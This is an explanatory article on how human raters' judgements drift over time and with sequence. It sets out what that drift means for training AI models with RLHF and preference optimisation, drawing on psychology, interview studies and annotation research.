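# Learning preferences from human ratings that drift as raters adapt

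## How human ratings train an AI model, and what it means for them to drift

Rater drift is any systematic change over time in how the same person judges the same output of an AI model. It matters because developers train AI assistants partly on such judgements. For example, a rater might read an assistant's draft of a letter asking a landlord to repair a boiler, and score it 6 out of 7 in January but 4 in June. The text is identical, so the difference must come from her, from what she has read since January, from what she now means by a 4, or from chance. A developer who trains on the January score will get a slightly different model from one who trains on the June score.

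### From judgements to a trained model

AI developers usually train models on human judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version OpenAI used to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on sample answers from hired contractors. RLHF itself then took three steps.

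In the first step, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, which are judgements of which of two answers is better. In the second step, the team fitted a reward model to the rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts. A reward model is a language model with a new final layer that gives any answer a single number, and fitting it means adjusting it until the answers people preferred get the higher numbers. In the third step, the policy, which is the AI model in training, wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty kept the policy from moving too far from its starting point. No person reads the answers in this step, so the reward model applies any pattern in the contractors' judgements to everything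 the policy writes.

The 6 and the 4 in the boiler example are scalar ratings, which are numbers given to one output on a fixed scale. OpenAI's contractors also rated overall quality from 1 to 7, but the team used those ratings to evaluate its models and trained the reward model on rankings. Rankings remain the common choice, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A developer can still train on ratings by turning them into comparisons, pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one. If a rival letter earns a 5 in June, the boiler letter beats it with its January score of 6 but loses with its June score of 4.

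### The Bradley–Terry formula and the stable target

To fit a reward model to comparisons, a developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ, the logistic function, turns any difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose letter A scores 2 and letter B scores 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the formula predicts that A wins about 73 comparisons in 100. Fitting reverses this calculation. If A won 73 of 100 recorded comparisons, the scores that make this record most probable are about 1 apart. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1, because the formula uses only the difference. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for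 statisticians, comparisons can therefore reveal differences between scores but never their absolute level.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. An answer's score is now implicit in how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did, and the same Bradley–Terry formula applies to that score.

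The formula does not include time. Each answer to a given prompt has one score, and the 73 in 100 could equally describe 73 people out of 100 or one person on 73 occasions out of 100. The formula rests on what Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call the stable target assumption, which is that for any prompt, one answer has a fixed probability of beating another, and disagreement is noise around that value. Rafailov and colleagues make this assumption when they treat the training data as a static set of comparisons generated by a single hidden reward function.

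Reinforcement learning was developed with rewards that stay fixed. In a board game, for example, the same final position is always a win. Lambert writes that this premise fails with people because "human preferences constantly drift throughout their experiences". *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes versions of the model in which scores vary with time, as extensions of a standard model whose scores are static. The model has long been used to rank sports players, whose scores change because they improve or decline. A letter about a boiler stays the same, so a change in its score means that the rater's judgment has changed.

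Assuming that raters' attitudes are stable can still be reasonable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists stable attitudes as one of three conditions that RLHF needs, along with a shared understanding of what raters are judging and an interface that does not distort their answers. It accepts that many tasks plausibly meet all three, especially when one answer is clearly better. For example, raters who reject a letter addressed to the wrong landlord in January will still reject it in June. The assumption is harder to defend for judgements of tone, helpfulness or appropriateness, where the difference between answers is small and the criterion is open to interpretation.

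### What can change between January and June

Suppose the boiler letter opens with two warm sentences about how miserable a cold flat is. The rater liked them in January, but by June she has read several hundred similar openings and they give her no pleasure. This is hedonic adaptation, a real fading of pleasure or displeasure with repeated exposure. Her 4 then accurately reflects a weaker experience. She has adapted only to what was repeated, so a curt letter of the same quality would not have lost two points. Repetition may also increase pleasure, as when people who taste a lot of wine come to enjoy it more and become choosier about it.

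The letter's rating can also fall because the other letters have got better. A rater judges an output against some level of quality, her reference point, much as lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just left hot water. If the assistant's letters have improved since January, a draft that stood out then now falls below that point. Her capacity for pleasure hasn't changed in this case, so an excellent letter would still delight her. She also lowers her ratings of warm and curt letters equally, provided they are equally good.

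Her pleasure and her standard may both have stayed the same while her use of the numbers changed. Perhaps in January she gave a 6 to any letter she would have sent without editing, but after a note from her employer about generous marking, she began to reserve the 6 for flawless letters. She would describe the draft in the same words in both months. This is scale recalibration, and it preserves the order of the letters, though it may change the distances between them. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss a closely related problem, which psychometricians call measurement non-invariance. One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, so their scores differ. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that repeating the question to the same person will not expose this difference, because each annotator applies the word consistently. When one person's reading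 of the word changes between January and June, a repeated question does reveal a change, but the result looks just like a change of mind.

And she may really have changed her mind. Since January she has learned that a letter like this ought to give the landlord a deadline, and the draft gives none. On reflection she now thinks less of it, can explain why, and ranks letters that set a deadline above it. A developer would usually want to keep this change and remove the recalibration. Whether the June judgement should always take precedence is a harder question, which a later section discusses. A test of stability alone cannot distinguish recalibration from a real change of mind. Ghafouri and colleagues list consistency over time among the marks of a genuine preference. This is a reasonable way to catch people who never had a view, but a rater who has learned something will fail the same test.

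Several of these changes can happen to one person in the same five months, and the number 4 does not separate them.

### Why noise averages out and a shared shift does not

The difference between the 6 and the 4 may also be random. She may have been in a hurry in June, or never had a firm opinion of the letter, and she might have given it a 5 the following morning. Such disagreement is common. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. RLHF still works because independent errors tend to cancel out over many ratings.

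If each rating of a letter is off by about one point, up or down, independently of the others, the average of 100 ratings is off by about a tenth of a point, and the average of 10,000 by about a hundredth. If every rater then gets used to better letters and marks this one down by two points, the average drops by two points whether there are 100 ratings or 10,000. Collecting more ratings reduces the random error but not the shift.

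Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work the same thing out for comparisons. Their paper is a hypothesis without new data, and it concerns raters under sustained distress, but the algebra applies to any lasting change in how people judge. Let p be the probability that an unaffected rater prefers answer A, let f be the fraction of labels that come from affected raters, and let δ be the amount by which the change moves an affected rater's probability. The training data then show a preference of

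p + f × δ

If p is 0.50, a fifth of the labels come from affected raters, and the change raises each affected rater's probability of choosing A by 0.15, then 53% of the labels will favor A on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits this share exactly scores A about 0.12 higher than B, whereas it would score them equally if no raters were affected.

With 100 labels on such a pair, chance alone moves the observed share by about 0.05, so nobody could detect a shift of 0.03. With 10,000 labels, chance moves it by about 0.005, a sixth of the shift. Few developers would collect 10,000 labels on one pair, but a reward model pools what it learns across all pairs that share a feature, so a small tilt towards, say, shorter openings can accumulate over a whole class of prompts. The third step of RLHF can then enlarge that tilt. In the idealised case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk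 analyse, an extra reward of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At a λ of 0.1, the odds more than triple.

The average shift is f × δ even when every rater judges alone, so it doesn't depend on raters influencing one another or working for the same company. Correlation between raters is a separate problem that makes the data less informative than their volume suggests. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, are worth about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the real correlation among RLHF raters, and the size of any average shift in a working system is also unknown.

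Whether drift averages out depends on its direction. If half the raters come to like warm openings less and half come to like them more, the average may barely change. But there is some reason to expect raters on the same project to drift in the same direction as they adapt, since they read outputs from the same models in the same months. Having raters compare two answers cancels any change that affects their view of both equally, but a fading taste for warmth lowers their opinion of only the warmer one.

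### Three time scales

Ratings can drift over spans other than January to June, and the causes differ with the span. Over seconds to hours, within a single working session, the main suspected cause is a shift in the rater's reference point. An average letter seems different after three poor ones than after three excellent ones. These effects can appear and vanish in an afternoon.

Over weeks to months, the outputs themselves change. Developers prefer to collect judgements on answers from their current models. Lambert describes a typical contract that delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks, with the aim of visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. If the project works, raters see better and better answers during those weeks, which gives their standards a reason to rise. There is little evidence on whether this happens with paid raters. Lambert lists "How does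 repetitive labeling of preference data shift one's preferences?" among the field's open questions, and most of what researchers know about moving standards comes from outside AI.

The remaining case is a person who uses one assistant for weeks. A paid rater may see answers from many models without using any of them, whereas a user sees the same phrases, compliments and answer length every day. Hedonic adaptation should be strongest under these conditions. Users' reactions can also affect training, because many products show a thumbs-up button or ask the user to choose between two answers, and some developers train later models on this feedback.

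## How the items a rater has just seen shift the next rating

Within a single session, a rater's reference point depends on the items she has just judged. Two psychological theories of this effect, which long predate language models, make numerical predictions. Both predict that the boiler letter's rating will change with the items judged just before it, but they differ on which features of those items matter.

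### A reference point that follows the items

The psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge a stimulus against an adaptation level, which is roughly an average of the stimuli they have met so far. Applied to ratings, a simple version of his idea needs two equations:

rating = a + b(q − ρ)

new ρ = ρ + α(q − ρ)

Here q is the quality of the item and ρ is the rater's reference point. An item at her reference point gets the rating a, and each point of quality above or below it changes the rating by b. After each item, her reference point moves a fraction α of the way towards that item's quality. If α is 0, the reference point never moves, and if α is 1, she compares each item only with the one before.

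Suppose a is 4 (the middle of a 7-point scale), b is 1, α is 0.3, and the rater starts with a reference point of 5. She reads three poor letters, each of quality 3, and rates them 2.0, 2.6 and 3.0. The ratings rise because she is getting used to poor letters, as her reference point falls to 4.4, then 4.0, then 3.7. She then rates an average letter of quality 5 at 5.3. If the first three letters had been excellent, with quality 7, her reference point would have risen to 6.3 and she would have rated the same average letter 2.7.

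Older items count for less. With α at 0.3, the latest item has a weight of 0.3 in the reference point, the one before it 0.21, and the one before that about 0.15. The effect of a run of bad letters therefore fades after several ordinary ones.

In a pairwise comparison ρ drops out, because the difference between two ratings made against the same reference point is b(q_A − q_B).

### Range and rank

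Helson's theory ran into trouble when experiments showed that the average of the earlier items was not enough to predict a judgement. In the 1960s Allen Parducci developed range–frequency theory in response. It places each judgement J between 0 (the bottom of the scale) and 1 (the top):

J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the item's position in the range, so an item halfway between the worst and the best has an R of 0.5. F is its rank, as the share of other items it beats. The weight w is usually close to 0.5, though experimenters can raise it by drawing attention to the ends of the range.

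A letter of quality 6 in a batch with qualities 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9 lies five eighths of the way from worst to best, so R is 0.625. It beats three of the other four letters, so F is 0.75. With w at 0.5, J is 0.69, or about 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. If the same letter is in a batch with qualities 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9, R is still 0.625, but the letter beats only one of the other four, so F falls to 0.25 and J to 0.44. The rating drops to about 3.6, although the worst and best letters are the same in both batches.

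Within each batch, the ratings put the letters in the right order, but comparisons across batches can be wrong. The letter of quality 7 in the second batch gets a rating of about 4.8, which is lower than the weaker letter's rating in the first. If the two letters answer the same prompt and a developer turns their ratings into a comparison, the weaker letter is marked as the preferred one.

Helson's theory also predicts a lower rating in the second batch, because the mean quality there is 6.2 instead of 4.2. The two theories can predict different ratings when batches have the same mean. Batches of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and of 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 both average 4, so a rater who judges against the average would give the letter of quality 6 the same rating in each. Parducci's formula gives it a 7 in the first of these batches, where it is the best letter, and about a 5.4 in the second.

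Range–frequency theory also weakens the argument that comparisons remove the effect of context. The gap between the letters of quality 6 and 9 is 0.31 in the first of Parducci's batches and 0.56 in the second. A rater who only picks the better letter will choose correctly in both batches. But some projects also ask how much better it is, and her answer could change with the batch.

### When neighbours pull a rating towards them

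Both theories predict contrast, where a good neighbour lowers a rating. Researchers also often find assimilation, where a good neighbour raises it.

The psychologist Robin Kramer describes a popular explanation based on similarity in PsyPost's *Our psychological biases mean order matters when we judge items in sequence* (2017). If two successive items look alike at first, judges notice further similarities and rate the second closer to the first (assimilation). If the items look different, judges notice more differences and rate them further apart (contrast). The best evidence is an experiment in which telling participants that two consecutive gymnasts came from the same country or from different countries changed whether their ratings showed assimilation or contrast. Kramer's own study of Olympic synchronised diving found contrast, with lower scores for pairs who followed a great dive. He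 suggests that judges who spend all day looking for tiny differences between two partners also look for differences between successive pairs. This hypothesis fits the theory, but it would be easy to invent a similar explanation if the scores had shown assimilation.

Assimilation may also come from giving the previous rating rather than from seeing the previous item. In most studies of faces, participants rate every face, so the two are hard to separate. In a 2021 British study described by Medical Xpress (2024), participants looked at one face without rating it and then rated the next, and their ratings showed contrast. A person who has just typed a 6 may use it as a starting point for the next number, and this pull may outweigh the contrast between the items.

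Ratings also depend on whether items appear together or one after another. In experiments from the 1980s, raters scored an unattractive face higher when it appeared beside an attractive one and lower when it came after one. If the same holds for text, raters might score a weak answer higher when a strong answer is on the same screen and lower when a strong answer was on the previous screen.

### What happened in 37,000 interviews

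The clearest large-scale evidence comes from job and scholarship interviews. *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024) analysed about 29,000 interviews for a German study grant and 8,000 at a consulting company. The organisers assigned candidates to interviewers and time slots more or less at random. Two other evaluators independently assessed each candidate, providing a measure of quality that did not depend on the interviewer.

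Interviewers in both settings showed a strong contrast effect. In the grant programme, 37% of interviews ended in a yes vote, and a candidate's chance of a yes was about 6 percentage points lower if the previous candidate had received one. At the company, the drop was about 13 percentage points, from an average of 31%. In the grant programme, the previous candidate's quality mattered about three times as much as the average other candidate's, roughly as expected if interviewers judge against a reference point that gives more weight to recent items. The previous candidate's quality mattered even though interviewers could revise their marks after meeting everyone.

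A negative correlation between successive votes could also come from the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a good draw makes another good draw less likely. In that case, two yes votes in a row should lower the chance of another yes more than one does, but Radbruch and Schiprowski found no sign of this. They also found that a candidate with strong cognitive skills lowered the next candidate's cognitive score much more than a candidate with strong social skills did, as we would expect if interviewers were comparing each candidate with the previous one.

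In the interviews, similarity made the contrast stronger, which is hard to reconcile with the simple similarity account. A yes vote for the previous candidate lowered the current candidate's chances by about 8 points when the previous candidate was more like the current one, in characteristics such as gender and field of study, than the candidate before that was. The drop was only about 2 points when the previous candidate was the less similar of the two. Radbruch and Schiprowski attribute this to memory, since similar people come to mind more easily and so weigh more in the standard of comparison. The gymnastics experiment and the interviews are compatible if similarity determines which earlier items a judge thinks of, while the task determines whether she looks for likenesses or differences. Nobody seems to have tested that combination directly.

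If the memory explanation also holds for people who rate AI answers, the contrast should be strongest among answers to the same prompt, like those that OpenAI's contractors ranked together. But an interview takes much longer than reading an answer, so the effect may not be the same size.

The effect of a yes vote on the next vote shrank from about 10 points early in a grant interviewer's sequence to 3 points near the end. It was about half as large after a gap of an hour or more, and close to zero the next day. Interviewers with more experience from earlier sessions showed just as much contrast as beginners. Adding an explanation of contrast effects to the grant programme's briefing barely changed the correlation between successive votes, and the estimates rule out a reduction of half or more.

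### Order effects in data annotation

People who label text for machine learning work under conditions much closer to those of AI raters. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for order effects in several older datasets. They fitted the equation

label = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × gold score + noise

where the gold score is an expert's answer or the best available substitute. If workers respond only to the item in front of them, β₁ should be zero. A positive β₁ points to assimilation, and a negative one to contrast or the gambler's fallacy.

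Two of the datasets had binary labels. In one, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and in the other, which of two events happened first. Among reasonably accurate workers, the logistic regression coefficient β₁ was −0.17 for the first task and −0.57 for the second. After answering "true", a worker's odds of answering "true" again were therefore about 16% and 43% lower, respectively, than after answering "false". The cause could be the gambler's fallacy, which matters for pairwise comparisons because a rater who has chosen the left-hand answer four times may feel that the right-hand one is due. Comparing answers in pairs can cancel out the rater's reference point, but it doesn't prevent this effect.

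Mathur and colleagues found assimilation in another dataset, in which workers used a 100-point slider to rate how well machine translations preserved the meaning of a sentence. For good workers, β₁ was only 0.03, compared with a coefficient of 0.74 for the gold score, and β₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-sentence task to 0.015 in the last third. For workers who failed the quality checks, β₁ was 0.19. Workers rated translations 0.18 standard deviations higher, on average, after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one. Averaging the ratings of 15 workers reduced this gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the sentences in the same order.

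The β₁ of 0.03 probably understates the effect. The translations had no expert scores, so the researchers used the average rating from at least 15 workers as the gold score. That average includes whatever bias the shared order produced, so controlling for the average hides part of that bias. Gradual drift causes an error in the other direction, because a worker who slowly becomes stricter during a session will give similar ratings to neighbouring items even if no item influences the next.

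The questions a rater has just answered can also shift the next rating. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022) in which annotators answered separate questions about whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. Annotators found hate speech in 46.6% of tweets when that question came first and in 39.3% when it came second. The share they called offensive hardly changed, at 35.4% and 33.8%. A project that asks raters about helpfulness and then about safety could have the same problem.

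These studies are old by the standards of AI development, and none of the labels in their datasets are preferences between a language model's answers. Tests on such preferences are hard to find. A developer who records the order in which each rater saw the pairs could run the regression by Mathur and colleagues on existing data, preferably with a gold score from raters who saw the pairs in a different order.

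### Randomising the order

The cheapest correction is to give each rater the items in her own random order. Mathur and colleagues recommend this, and the reference-point model can show how much it achieves. Suppose the quality of the letters in a session varies with a standard deviation of s. Random neighbours then add an error to each rating with a standard deviation of

b × s × √(α / (2 − α))

With b and s at 1 and α at 0.3, the error in one rater's rating of a letter is about 0.42 points. If ten raters each see the letters in a separate random order, the error in their average falls to about 0.13, but it stays at 0.42 if they all share one order, even if that order is random.

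Randomisation therefore turns a bias into noise without removing it from any individual rating. This is a serious limitation in a competition, where one unlucky position can lose someone a medal, but less so for a reward model, since more data can largely make up for the noise. That may take a lot of data. In a simulation by Radbruch and Schiprowski, raising the number of interviews per candidate from three to about ten halved the influence of the previous candidates on final decisions. They also simulated an order that kept similar candidates apart, which reduced the average contrast by about 40%.

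Shuffling cannot help with anything that all the items in a session share, such as a general improvement in the letters between January and June. It also cannot help when bad outputs become rare and raters start to call milder cases "bad".

### Estimating the shift and subtracting it

If recent items influence ratings in a regular way, it should be possible to work backwards from the ratings to the rater's impressions. Mozer, Pashler and colleagues proposed doing this in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies* (2010). They start from the observation that people cannot use a rating scale absolutely and rely on reference points from recent experience. In *An Unsupervised Decontamination Procedure for Improving the Reliability of Human Judgments* (2011), Mozer, Link and Pashler introduced a version that does not need training examples with known answers, and reported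 significant improvements in the impressions it recovered. Both papers come from cognitive science and predate RLHF.

A developer needs statistical inference, not just algebra, to recover the quality of the letters, because real ratings contain random error. If he knew a, b, α and the rater's starting point, he could rearrange the first equation at the start of this section to find the quality of each letter and use the second to update the reference point. From error-free ratings of 2.0, 2.6, 3.0 and 5.3, he would recover the true qualities of 3, 3, 3 and 5. With real ratings, each error goes into the estimated reference point and stays there. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimate will typically be off by 3 points after 100 ratings, which makes it useless on a 7-point scale. The effect of a wrong guess about the starting point never fades either. To correct the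 estimate, the developer needs outside information, such as anchor items or other raters' judgements of the same letters.

Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, work on a related problem, which is that a rater at the start of a session does not know how good the items will be. In their model, the score for item number t is

r / (t + 1) + noise

where r is the item's rank, counting from the worst, among the t items so far. The first item has rank 1 and scores one half, however good it is. Later scores spread out as the rater learns what the pool looks like. This is close to Parducci's theory with all the weight on rank. Wang and Pananjady prove that if the order is random, a rater who wants to predict each item's final standing with the smallest squared error should score in exactly this way. So a conscientious rater can still give misleading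 scores.

In a test of this idea, crowd workers saw circles one at a time and rated each by which tenth of the whole pool its size fell into. Workers who had seen five small circles gave the next five, which were large, an average score of 8.99 out of 10. Another group rated the same five large circles twice, and their average fell from 7.94 the first time to 6.78 the second, within one short task. But the instructions told workers to judge each circle relative to the others, so the shift is probably larger than it would be for raters using a scale with fixed definitions.

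In another experiment, 50 workers saw five circles in the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2, where 1 is the smallest. Afterwards, half of them remembered that the last circle was larger than the first. Of those 25, 16 had given scores that disagreed with that memory.

The model predicts this mistake, and the estimator that Wang and Pananjady propose can undo it. Without noise, the five circles score 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.33, so the raw scores put the last circle at the bottom. The estimator takes the scores in order and calculates the rank that would have produced each one. A fifth item that scores 0.33 must have rank 2, because 2/6 is 0.33. The estimator therefore inserts it second from the bottom, which recovers the true order. With noise, the average error in the ranking grows in proportion to the noise, and Wang and Pananjady prove that no other method can do better by more than a constant factor.

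These guarantees depend on the model being right, and the tests of the estimator used scores simulated from that same model. The model gives every earlier item the same influence, but in the interviews the most recent candidate mattered far more than the rest. It also ignores anchoring on the previous score and raters who notice they started too harshly but stay harsh to be fair. Wang and Pananjady recommend using the estimator as a second opinion, for example to flag a job candidate whose corrected rank differs from the raw one.

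A rater who has already read thousands of AI answers knows roughly what to expect, so in this model her early scores in a new session should be nearly as informative as her late ones. But experience from previous sessions did not reduce contrast in the interview data, which casts some doubt on this. Her knowledge also goes out of date when the pool of answers changes. Wang and Pananjady give the example of an employer whose applicants improve from year to year, and a rater has the same problem when the assistant she rates improves from week to week.

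## How raters' standards move when outputs improve or violations become rare

As an AI model improves, its raters see fewer bad outputs. Those who score answers may come to expect more, and those who flag violations, such as insults or dangerous instructions, may begin to flag milder cases. Psychologists have tested in controlled experiments whether people broaden a category when examples of it become rare. The clearest evidence that people raise their expectations of machine-generated output comes from synthetic speech, and very little comes from paid raters of AI answers.

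### Blue dots and unethical experiments

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with Harvard students. In Study 1, each student saw 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue, one at a time for half a second, and pressed a key to say whether each dot was blue. In the stable group, half the dots came from the blue half of the spectrum throughout. In the decreasing group, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% by dot 351 and stayed there. Nobody told the students whether their answers were right. The analysis covered 21 students.

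The stable group judged each colour the same way in the last 200 trials as in the first 200. The decreasing group came to call more of the ambiguous dots blue, including shades they had earlier called "not blue". Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change.

The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared even when the researchers told students beforehand that blue dots would become less common, and also when the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 6% all at once. In another version, they asked some students to judge a dot the same way each time they saw it. They gave others the same instruction and offered a $10 bonus to the five most consistent participants. Both groups' judgments still shifted. Based on the statistical model's coefficients, the shift was about 30% smaller with the instruction and the bonus than with neither, but about 27% larger with the instruction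 alone. Most students could not expect to win the bonus, so a better incentive might do more.

When the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, students' standard for blue became stricter, and they called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

Two studies used more complicated categories. In one, 48 students judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rare, the students began to call faces threatening that they had earlier judged not threatening. In the other, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. A third of the first 96 proposals were unethical, and the share then fell in steps to about 4%. The students began to reject more of the ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people an itch-causing plant as a remedy for itching. Of the seven studies, the ethics one is most like labelling AI outputs,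 because the students read short texts and applied a moral category that has no agreed boundary.

### Feedback reverses the direction

Research on visual search had long found the opposite. In simulated baggage screening, people miss many more guns and knives when 2% of bags contain one than when 50% do. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) traced much of the contradiction to feedback. In the study, 51 people judged 600 dots while being told after each answer whether it was correct, and another 600 without being told. In both halves, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the original study. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue and rejected some that were clearly blue.

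The proposed explanation is that a person adjusts her standard using what she can keep track of. Without feedback, she only knows how often she answers "yes". When targets become rare, she says it less, suspects that she has become too strict, and loosens her standard. With feedback, she can also see her mistakes. Suppose she misses a tenth of the targets and wrongly accepts a tenth of everything else. In 1,000 trials with 50% targets, she makes 50 mistakes of each kind. With 10% targets, she makes 10 misses and 90 false alarms. Most of her corrections are now for saying "yes" too readily, so she becomes stricter.

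Experts react in the same direction. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, showed images of white blood cells to 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, who decided whether each was a blast cell, an abnormal cell that is often a sign of leukaemia. The share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%. The researchers measured strictness with the criterion from signal detection theory:

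c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of blast cells that a person correctly identifies, F is the share of other cells that she wrongly calls blasts, and z converts a share into units of the standard normal distribution. If H is 0.8 and F is 0.2, c is 0 and she favors neither answer. If H is 0.7 and F is 0.1, c is 0.38, which means she is reluctant to call a cell a blast.

With feedback, both groups became stricter when blast cells became rare, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. The average for novices who began without feedback went from 0.04 to −0.09, the direction Levari and colleagues would predict, but this could easily be chance. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) reports a similar result from a larger online study, in which 803 people judged skin lesions in blocks of 80 images containing either 50% or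 20% melanomas. Without feedback, c was 0.34 in the 50% blocks and 0.31 in the 20% blocks, a difference that is also too small to count as evidence.

So categories widen less dependably than the seven original studies suggest. In their review, Lyu and colleagues find the effect most robust when the category has no clear standard, as with "blue", and inconsistent when there is more of a right answer, as in deciding whether two photographs show the same person. People also tend to become stricter when they know how rare the targets are, even without feedback. The students who were warned still widened their idea of blue, but they were told only the direction of the change, and "blue" has no correct boundary to return to.

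Feedback can also affect judgements after it stops. When Lyu and colleagues repeated their experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who received feedback in the first half did not widen the category in the second half, when they received none. In Wolfe's data, people became less willing to call a lesion cancerous after a block with feedback and few melanomas, and more willing after a block with feedback and many melanomas. These shifts were small to moderate, and their size did not depend significantly on the delay between blocks, which could be a day or more.

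### A changed concept or many small influences

Levari and colleagues describe the effect as a change in a concept, but it could also be a by-product of the sequential effects from the previous section. Earlier dots and answers influence each judgement even when the mix of dots stays the same. A statistical model of these influences, fitted to people's behaviour while the proportion of blue dots was fixed, predicts how far their judgements move when that proportion falls. On this account, judgements shift because these same influences stop balancing out when nearly all the recent dots are purple.

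Range–frequency theory offers another explanation, based on a dot's position relative to the others. A dot from the middle of the spectrum is bluer than half the dots at the start and 94% of them at the end. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a follow-up by Levari that supports this. The effect shrank or disappeared when he extended the range of the rare category so that ambiguous items kept their relative position. The available data may not distinguish this theory from a model in which each trial adjusts the person's criterion. According to *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, both can predict the size and time course of the colour effect.

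That abstract also bears on whether people see colours differently or only use the word "blue" differently. In a task that asked only how similar colours were, people who saw mostly one category (90% of the colours) perceived similarity differently from people who saw an even mix. This suggests that more than the label changes, at least for colours.

The dispute affects how long we should expect the effect to last. If it comes from the last few items, it may disappear overnight, as the contrast between interview candidates almost did. If people have formed a new concept, the effect should still be there days later. In the melanoma study, blocks without feedback had almost no detectable influence on the next block, which hints that the effect fades quickly. But people in those blocks had barely shifted, so there was little to carry over.

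Albrecht and Spektor also question how general the effect is. Studies of body size found it when people judged women's bodies but not men's, which is hard to explain if people respond only to frequencies. They also trained a small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. The network favoured the common category and identified only 61% of the rare items. They conclude that simple learning from a sequence is not enough to produce the human effect. However, the network learned from correct labels, which makes it more like the people who received feedback, who also favoured the common category.

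### Raters who label harmful outputs

None of these participants labelled AI outputs, so what follows is inference. A rater who decides whether answers are harmful resembles the student on the ethics board, because both apply a category with a vague boundary and seldom learn whether they were right. If safety training makes harmful answers rare, the rater will probably start to flag some answers that she used to accept.

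If a rater flags more borderline answers as harmful ones become rare, her flags will hide part of the model's improvement. Suppose she reads 1,000 answers in January, of which 300 are plainly harmful and 200 are borderline. She flags all of the harmful ones and a quarter of the borderline ones, or 350 answers. By June only 30 are plainly harmful, but 200 are still borderline and she now flags half of those, so she flags 130 answers. Her flags have fallen by 63%. By her January standard she would have flagged 80, a fall of 77%. Training on her June labels would also teach the model to avoid answers that she accepted in January.

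A rater may also become more lenient. If her employer tells her that only 3% of answers break the rules, she may want stronger evidence before flagging one, and so miss real violations. Her training could matter too. If she practised on examples with known labels and half of them were harmful, the melanoma results suggest that she may begin live work too ready to flag answers, whereas she may be too reluctant if nearly all of them were harmless. A developer therefore cannot assume that labels will become more severe over time, and should record what raters know about the rate of violations and what feedback they have had.

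Lyu and colleagues suggest slipping cases with known answers into the normal workload and giving immediate feedback on those. They note that nobody knows whether occasional feedback works like feedback on every trial. Harmful outputs add another difficulty because someone has to decide the correct answers for the borderline cases, which are the ones raters come to judge differently.

### People who watch an agent learn

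In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) looked for changes in people's standards as they watched software agents learn three simple video games. Their data came from 50 people, who gave continuous ratings between −1 and 1 for five minutes of a bowling game and ten minutes each of a treasure hunt and hide and seek. Ji and Chen suspected that people reward an agent for exploring at first, then penalise the same behaviour once they expect the agent to head for the treasure.

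To check, they used an image-recognition model to find clips in which the agent behaved almost identically. The ratings of these clips varied widely, even between different moments in one person's session. The pattern was weaker in bowling, where there is less to explore.

This shows that ratings were inconsistent, but not that standards rose. Showing a rise would require later ratings of matching clips to be lower on average, and inattention or slow reactions could equally explain scattered ratings. Each clip also contains only three consecutive images, so a person might reasonably rate the same images differently depending on what the agent had just done. For example, they might approve of the agent walking past a wall on its way to a treasure, but not on its fourth lap of the room.

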